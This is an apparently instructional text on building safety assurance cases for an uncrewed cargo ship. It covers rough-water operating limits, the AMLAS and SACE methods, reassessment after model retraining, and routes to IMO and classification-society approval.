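*The ship may continue its voyage in open water in waves of up to 3.5 m. Sailing in waves above 2.5 m will cause no more than one serious collision per 10,000 ship-years.*

The ship's overall target is one collision per 1,000 ship-years, and rough water is allowed a tenth of that, or one per 10,000 ship-years. If waves are between 2.5 and 3.5 m for 2 percent of the time, or 175 hours a year, the target is one collision per 1.75 million hours in such waves. No sea trial can last that long, so the assurance case has to rest mainly on physical limits and targeted tests.

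The claim also has to define wave height. Mariners usually mean significant wave height, which is the average height of the highest third of the waves, and single waves can be much higher. By a standard approximation, the highest of N waves is H·√(½ ln N), where H is the significant height. At a 10-second period, 1,000 waves pass in under three hours, and if H is 3.5 m, the highest of them is about 6.5 m.

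Every other condition in the ODD must still hold, including a working GNSS and shore link. Between 2.5 and 3.5 m, the navigation function is outside its original ODD, but the ship stays inside its operational envelope in a degraded state. Above 3.5 m, the ship enters a fallback state.

| Subclaim | Evidence | Strongest doubt |
|---|---|---|
| Detection: the ship measures wave height to within 0.2 m and starts its fallback in time | Comparisons of its motion sensors with wave buoys | Wave height does not show how many small boats the radar misses |
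| Adaptation: corrected steering holds the course up to 3.5 m | Trials up to 2.5 m; calculation and simulation above that | Following seas can reduce rudder force faster than the ship can estimate the loss |
| Limits: the safety filter leaves enough room to stop | Stopping trials; a proof for the filter | The filter cannot avoid a boat that is missing from its input |
| Fallback: above 3.5 m, the ship can head into the waves or retreat | Trials with the link cut; drift calculations | The same waves can stop the engines |
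| Monitoring: shore staff notice when the evidence no longer fits | Logs of prediction errors, filter corrections and near-collisions | A boat that nobody detected leaves no entry in the log |

The detection subclaim depends on how fast waves can grow during the hour the ship needs to prepare its fallback. If they can grow by 0.3 m in that time, and the ship's wave measurement may be 0.2 m too low, it has to start preparing at a measured 3.0 m to be ready before waves exceed the permitted 3.5 m. The permission therefore adds only half a metre to the wave height in which the ship can sail normally.

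For steering, a modest wave-height limit is much easier to defend than a high one. Two formulas fit the ship's trials, and their predictions differ widely in 6 m waves. In 3.5 m waves, one predicts that the rudder loses 7 percent of its effect and the other predicts 10 percent, and the ship can tolerate either loss. A few trials in 3 to 3.5 m waves, with a crew aboard, could check these predictions directly.

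Following seas are more serious. On the crest of a 3.5 m wave with an 8-second period, water passes the rudder at about 4.6 m/s instead of 6, which leaves about 60 percent of the usual force. In the strong wind of the steering example, the ship would then need 0.67 rad of rudder but has only 0.61. The claim should therefore exclude courses with following seas in such a wind.

Small boats are the hardest problem, because sea clutter hides them from radar and spray blocks the cameras. The owner could plausibly argue that few small boats go out in 3 m waves, but those still out there may be in difficulty and unable to move away. Unless trials show that the ship can detect small boats in such waves, its permission should cover only routes well away from fishing grounds.

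High waves are the reason for using the fallback, but they can also cause engine failure. The evidence for the fallback must therefore include a calculation of how the ship would drift with its engines stopped in 3.5 m waves and the accompanying wind.

The claim depends on all five subclaims being true. If an assessor is 95 percent confident in each, confidence in the whole claim may be as low as 75 percent, depending on how much the doubts overlap. Extra evidence helps most where confidence is lowest, which here is in the subclaim about small boats.

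### If the cause is an opponent

*Assured Autonomy* (2020) emphasises that an assurance argument is useful only in its intended context, which includes its assumptions about faults and threats. The example ship's claim assumes that nobody is trying to harm the ship, so the claim does not cover an opponent who waits for 3 m waves, jams GNSS and the shore link, and sends two fast boats.

| Subclaim | Result | Reason |
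|---|---|---|
| Detection | Holds only in part | Motion sensors still measure the waves, but the boats can approach through sea clutter |
| Adaptation | Mostly holds | Gyroscope and rudder readings need no outside signal; a rope around the propeller would defeat it |
| Limits | Fails | Boats faster than the ship can leave it without a safe command |
| Fallback | Fails | The opponent can wait on a predictable retreat route, and the ship cannot call for help |
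| Monitoring | Fails | Shore staff learn of the attack too late, and old logs do not predict the next one |

The calculation behind the claim also fails, because it spread the risk over 175 hours of rough water a year and an opponent can choose to act during those hours.

A separate assurance case for contested waters could state what the opponent is assumed to be capable of, such as jamming signals within 20 km and sending two boats at 15 m/s. Engineers could then look for the worst attack within those limits without estimating its probability. The resulting claim would apply only within those limits, so it would not cover an attack with three boats.

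### AMLAS for learned components

Researchers at the University of York have developed methods for building such cases. AMLAS, short for Assurance of Machine Learning for use in Autonomous Systems, covers a single learned component, such as the example ship's image recognition. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, divide the work into six stages:

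1. Scoping gives the component its share of the ship's safety requirements.
2. The requirements stage turns that share into measurable performance.
3. Data management shows that the data suit those requirements.
4. Model learning produces a model and tests it during development.
5. Verification tests the model on data that its developers did not use.
6. Deployment shows that the results still hold on the ship's own equipment.

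At the end of each stage, engineers fill in a ready-made argument pattern, a diagram that links claims to their context and evidence. Developers may repeat stages, for instance when a failed test reveals a gap in the data.

The second stage is often the hardest to get right. In an example from Hawkins and colleagues, a car must identify pedestrians at a crossing. This translates into a requirement that the box the image model draws be at most 10 percent larger in any dimension than the smallest box that contains the pedestrian. The example ship needs 900 m to stop if rough water cuts its deceleration to 0.02 m/s². The system requirement might therefore be to detect every boat over 5 m long before it is within 900 m. The image model would then need a maximum miss rate at, say, 1,200 m, in waves of 2.5 to 3.5 m.

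AMLAS allows engineers to set less demanding requirements for a learned component when a conventional one provides redundancy. For the example ship, engineers should not relax the requirements much for rough water, because waves impair its radar and cameras at the same time.

The method also assumes, by design, that the safety requirements given to the component are correct. The assurance case for the whole system has to show that they are. If nobody on the project thought of towlines, the image model could pass all six stages and still cause the ship to cross one.

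### SACE for the whole ship

Safety Assurance of Autonomous Systems in Complex Environments (SACE) covers the whole system. *The Safety of Autonomy* (McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues, 2024) describes its eight phases, which are applied here to the example ship.

| Phase | Work for the example ship |
|---|---|
| 1. Operating context | Define the waves, traffic and routes that the claim covers |
| 2. Hazardous scenarios | Describe dangerous encounters, such as a small boat ahead in 3 m waves |
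| 3. Safe operating concept | Explain how the ship stays safe in normal and difficult conditions |
| 4. Safety requirements | Set figures, such as the distance needed to stop |
| 5. Design | Give each requirement to a component, and use AMLAS for the learned ones |
| 6. Hazardous failures | Trace the effects of missed boats, stopped engines and lost links |
| 7. Operation out of context | Show what the ship does above 3.5 m |
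| 8. Verification | Test the scenarios in simulation and at sea |

McDermid and colleagues include phase 7 because it is unrealistic to assume that a system will always stay within its intended domain. The phase applies where handing control back to a person is impracticable or unethical. The University of York manual divides it into activities that include assuring that the system recognises the domain's boundary, assuring its transitions out of the domain and back into it, and defining a minimum-risk strategy for operating outside it.

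The owner's claim moves operation in waves between 2.5 and 3.5 m from phase 7, where the ship only had to reach safety, to phase 3, where it has to navigate normally. McDermid and colleagues say phase 3 should cover demanding sea states. Showing that the ship can navigate normally in these waves takes much more evidence than showing that it can reach safety.

York has two further methods that connect SACE with AMLAS. One examines how errors in sensing and perception could lead to dangerous decisions, and would suit the case of the tug and its tow. The other looks for decisions that would be undesirable even if the ship perceived its surroundings perfectly, and could reveal a planner that always gives way to boats trying to divert it.

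McDermid and colleagues report more experience with AMLAS than with SACE. Developers have used AMLAS for wildfire detection from satellites, decision support in healthcare and, without its creators' involvement, emergency braking in cars. These projects show that other engineers can apply the method, but not that the resulting systems have fewer accidents.

McDermid and colleagues acknowledge that their approach is not precise about how much evidence a case needs. Two assessors could follow it correctly and still disagree about whether 59 stopping trials are enough. The owner should therefore agree on the amount of evidence with the approving authority before paying for the trials.

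### Which evidence survives a new model

Retraining a model can invalidate its assurance case, because nobody can reliably predict how even a small change in the data will affect the model. Repeating all six stages of AMLAS after every change would be slow. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes keeping the parts of the case that a change leaves intact and reassessing the rest.

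The process begins before deployment, when engineers find the assumptions in the case that could become false and build a monitor for each. In an example from Picardi and colleagues, an object classifier is right 87 percent of the time and encounters a relevant object once every 10 hours, so it makes an error about every 77 hours. If such objects start to appear every hour, it will make an error about every 8 hours, although the model has not changed. A monitor that counts encounters would detect this. The example ship could have the same problem on a new route with ten times as many fishing boats.

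When a monitor raises an alert, people analyse what the change means for the case. They may decide to restrict the system's operation instead of retraining it, for example by keeping the ship off the new route. If they do retrain, they try to leave most of the model fixed, so that more of the old evidence stays valid. Suppose the example ship's developers freeze most of the image network and retrain its last layers on pictures of rough seas:

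| Existing evidence | After the change |
|---|---|
| Stopping trials | Valid, because braking has not changed |
| Checks on the labels of old images | Valid |
| Proof for the safety filter | Valid only if detection errors stay within its assumptions |
| Detection rates in fog and calm water | Developers must measure them again |
| Alarm thresholds based on the network's internal values | Developers must recalculate those that use the retrained layers |

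The fourth row is easy to overlook. The new images show only rough seas, but the retrained layers process every image, so the network may now miss boats that it used to find in fog.

Transfer assurance suits updates made between voyages. Picardi and colleagues consider only offline retraining and acknowledge that they do not yet have a strategy for partial assurance of models that learn incrementally. They also expect human experts to assess each change, which is not possible on an uncrewed ship in a storm without a shore link.

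Software aboard could still check some of the case's assumptions. *ACCESS* (2024) argues for moving some assurance work from development to operation, and presents a case study of an autonomous underwater vehicle with a formally verified model of its safety controller. On the example ship, software could mark the limits subclaim as unsupported if the ship decelerated at less than 0.02 m/s² in a test, and the ship would then enter its fallback. Withdrawing a permission automatically in this way is much safer than granting one.

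### Whether the ship may change during the voyage

The team behind the *Mayflower*, an uncrewed research ship that set out across the Atlantic in 2021, kept its models fixed during transit so that they would not produce new behaviour at sea. DARPA's LINC programme instead aims to develop control laws that the vehicle updates in real time.

Fixed models have a strong practical advantage because the ship sails with the same software that testers examined. After an accident, investigators can also rerun that software on the recorded data. But a fixed model may no longer describe a ship that has iced up or lost half its rudder. A supporter of LINC would say that damage has already changed the ship's behaviour, so fixing the software does not preserve the behaviour that testers approved.

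This argument is persuasive for control but much weaker for perception, where the ship gets no feedback about its mistakes. The owner can also choose something between a fixed model and free learning:

| Approach | What the assessor examines | Delay before the ship can use a change | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed models | The exact software that will sail | Not applicable | Cannot follow damage or ice |
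| Range of change approved in advance | All permitted values, how fast they may change, and when adaptation must stop | Seconds to minutes | No help if the ship needs a value outside the range |
| New approval after each change | Each new version | Days or longer | Needs a link; the ship sails on the old version meanwhile |

Seeking new approval after each change is impractical when updates are frequent. A model that updates every hour produces 240 versions in a ten-day voyage. At one working day per version, an assessor would need about a year to review them all.

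Adaptation can be approved in advance if someone can check the whole range of permitted changes. Engineers can do this for the example ship's controller gains by checking the worst permitted combination. They can't check every set of weights a large network might learn, but they can limit its output. If a learned correction may add at most 0.05 rad of rudder, it can change the undamaged ship's steady turn rate by at most 0.0025 rad/s, or about 9° a minute, whatever the network's weights. The assessor can then examine whether the fixed controller copes with the worst such correction.

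The limit on the correction also restricts how much it can help. If the rudder loses half its effect, the ship needs an extra 0.4 rad of rudder angle in the strong wind, eight times what the correction is allowed to add.

For the example ship, the best combination is to approve ranges for the gains and any learned steering correction in advance, and to keep perception fixed during the voyage. New image models should be introduced only in port, after a partial reassessment.

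### What classification societies and aviation guidance allow

Classification societies, which set technical standards for ships and inspect them, have begun to address learning in operation. The French society Bureau Veritas recommends in its *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (2025) that a qualified human expert continuously supervise, interpret and document any continuous learning. A qualified person should also monitor live updates. Every update should go through each stage of the system's life cycle, including data checks and evaluation, and the owner should be able to justify the update.

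Under this guidance, a ship can therefore learn continuously only while it is in contact, because someone must supervise the learning. If the example ship loses its link, it should stop adapting any learned model. Even with a link, putting hourly updates through every stage would be close to seeking a new approval for each one.

A change that affects the operational context needs a new approval. Bureau Veritas includes the ODD and the operational envelope in that context, so raising the wave limit from 2.5 to 3.5 m would need one. The owner has to obtain it before the voyage, even if the ship's new steering values work well.

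The guidance is less clear about simple estimates. Bureau Veritas lists linear regression among its examples of machine-learning algorithms, and the example ship estimates its rudder effect by fitting a straight line to data. On a strict reading, that is continuous learning and needs constant expert supervision, although marine engineers have long treated such estimates as ordinary control. The owner should settle this with the society early, preferably by having it approve the range of values the estimate can take.

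For agents that learn by trial and error, Bureau Veritas recommends boundaries for safe exploration, limits on new actions and circuit breakers. These resemble ranges approved in advance, though the agents still need constant supervision. The guidance doesn't cover language models or the integration of learned components into larger systems, so it leaves out assistants like Semantic Lookout and much of the assurance argument for the whole ship.

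The guidance also includes a sample evaluation of a ship-detection model. The model must reach an accuracy of at least 0.80 on inputs outside its training distribution, and the sample results show a mean of 0.82 and a minimum of 0.76. The model passes in this example, although its minimum is below the threshold and it is wrong nearly one time in five on average. Bureau Veritas offers the figures only as an illustration and reserves the right to reject an owner's criteria. An owner should not copy these figures into an assurance case for a ship with nobody aboard.

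In a sample incident closer to the example ship's problem, radar noise in severe weather causes a false collision warning, the crew switches to manual control, and the developers plan to retrain the model on noisy data at the next maintenance. An uncrewed ship would need a fallback in place of the crew, but its retraining could also wait until port.

Researchers at DNV doubt that one approval is enough for a system that learns. Early guidance on machine learning from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency concentrated on models that developers train offline and freeze before approval. An owner who wants the ship to learn freely at sea will therefore find little support in either shipping or aviation.

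### The route to approval for a cargo ship

IMO's code for autonomous ships took effect on 1 July 2026 and is voluntary. It covers cargo ships of 500 gross tonnage or more, according to the U.S. Coast Guard's *Adoption of the International Code for the Safety of Maritime Autonomous Surface* (2026). Gross tonnage measures enclosed volume, not weight, and equals V·(0.2 + 0.02 log₁₀V) for a volume of V cubic metres. The example ship has a volume of 3,000 m³, so its gross tonnage is about 809 and it falls under the code. The code does not cover passenger ferries such as the *Olympia Dream Seto* or the small boats used in most adaptation experiments.

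DNV's *IMO MSC 111* (2026) explains that the code applies to individual autonomous functions even if a crew performs the others. Approval requires a risk assessment. A human master must be able to intervene but need not be aboard. The flag administration, the authority of the country where the ship is registered, must also certify the remote operations centre. Because the code is goal-based, it sets out what the ship must achieve and leaves much of the method to the owner. An assurance case is a natural way to show that the owner's method meets those goals.

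The example ship's owner should start by defining the operational context, including the wave limit, the routes and the permitted adaptation, because the risk assessment depends on it. The owner can then agree on the evidence with the flag administration and the classification society, run the trials, and apply first for approval of a version with a crew aboard. Japan's two-stage inspection is a precedent for widening permission in steps. Approving authorities may well favour this approach. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026), a vice president of the classification society ABS, sees the industry moving from early ideas of fully unmanned ships towards supervised and remotely supported ones.

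Approval by the flag administration does not guarantee access to other countries' waters. Friedman, working from the draft, notes that IMO urges coastal states to admit autonomous ships if those states are convinced that the ships fully comply with the code. She adds that even unintended information gathering by a ship's systems might threaten a coastal state's security, and the ship's passage might then not count as innocent under the law of the sea. A ship that records everything around it to learn could face this objection, so its owner may have to limit what the ship stores near a foreign coast.

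The rules will probably change during the example ship's working life. The timetable comes from IMO:

| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 2026 | The Maritime Safety Committee resumes work on a framework for gathering experience with the code |
| 2028 | Development of a mandatory code |
| By 1 July 2030 | Expected adoption of the mandatory code |
| 1 January 2032 | Expected entry into force |

The Coast Guard expects the committee to finalise the framework in December, but IMO's own plan lists only re-establishing the working group that will develop it. DNV gives 2032 as the earliest date for a mandatory code and reports that the committee may revisit the timetable.

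DNV also reports that IMO may adopt the mandatory code before the experience-building phase is complete. Doing so would avoid an open-ended wait, but the binding rules could then be based on few voyages in difficult conditions. Owners would help more by submitting data on storms, lost links and failed adaptations than by reporting only successful trips.

### Approval for warships

Friedman points out that the draft code does not apply to warships, and neither does the convention it builds on. A navy therefore has to decide for itself what evidence it needs. The safety-argument templates that Bloomfield and colleagues wrote for the UK's defence laboratory show that the same kind of case can also be used for naval ships, if it treats an opponent as part of the normal context.

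The US Department of Defense's directive on autonomy in weapon systems, as revised in January 2023, required rigorous verification and realistic testing. It also required new testing after changes to a system's operating state, including changes due to machine learning. This retesting requirement is hard to reconcile with LINC's aim of updating control laws within seconds, unless testers have examined the permitted range of updates beforehand. The directive did not apply to unarmed platforms, so it would not have covered an uncrewed supply ship without weapons, even in a war zone.
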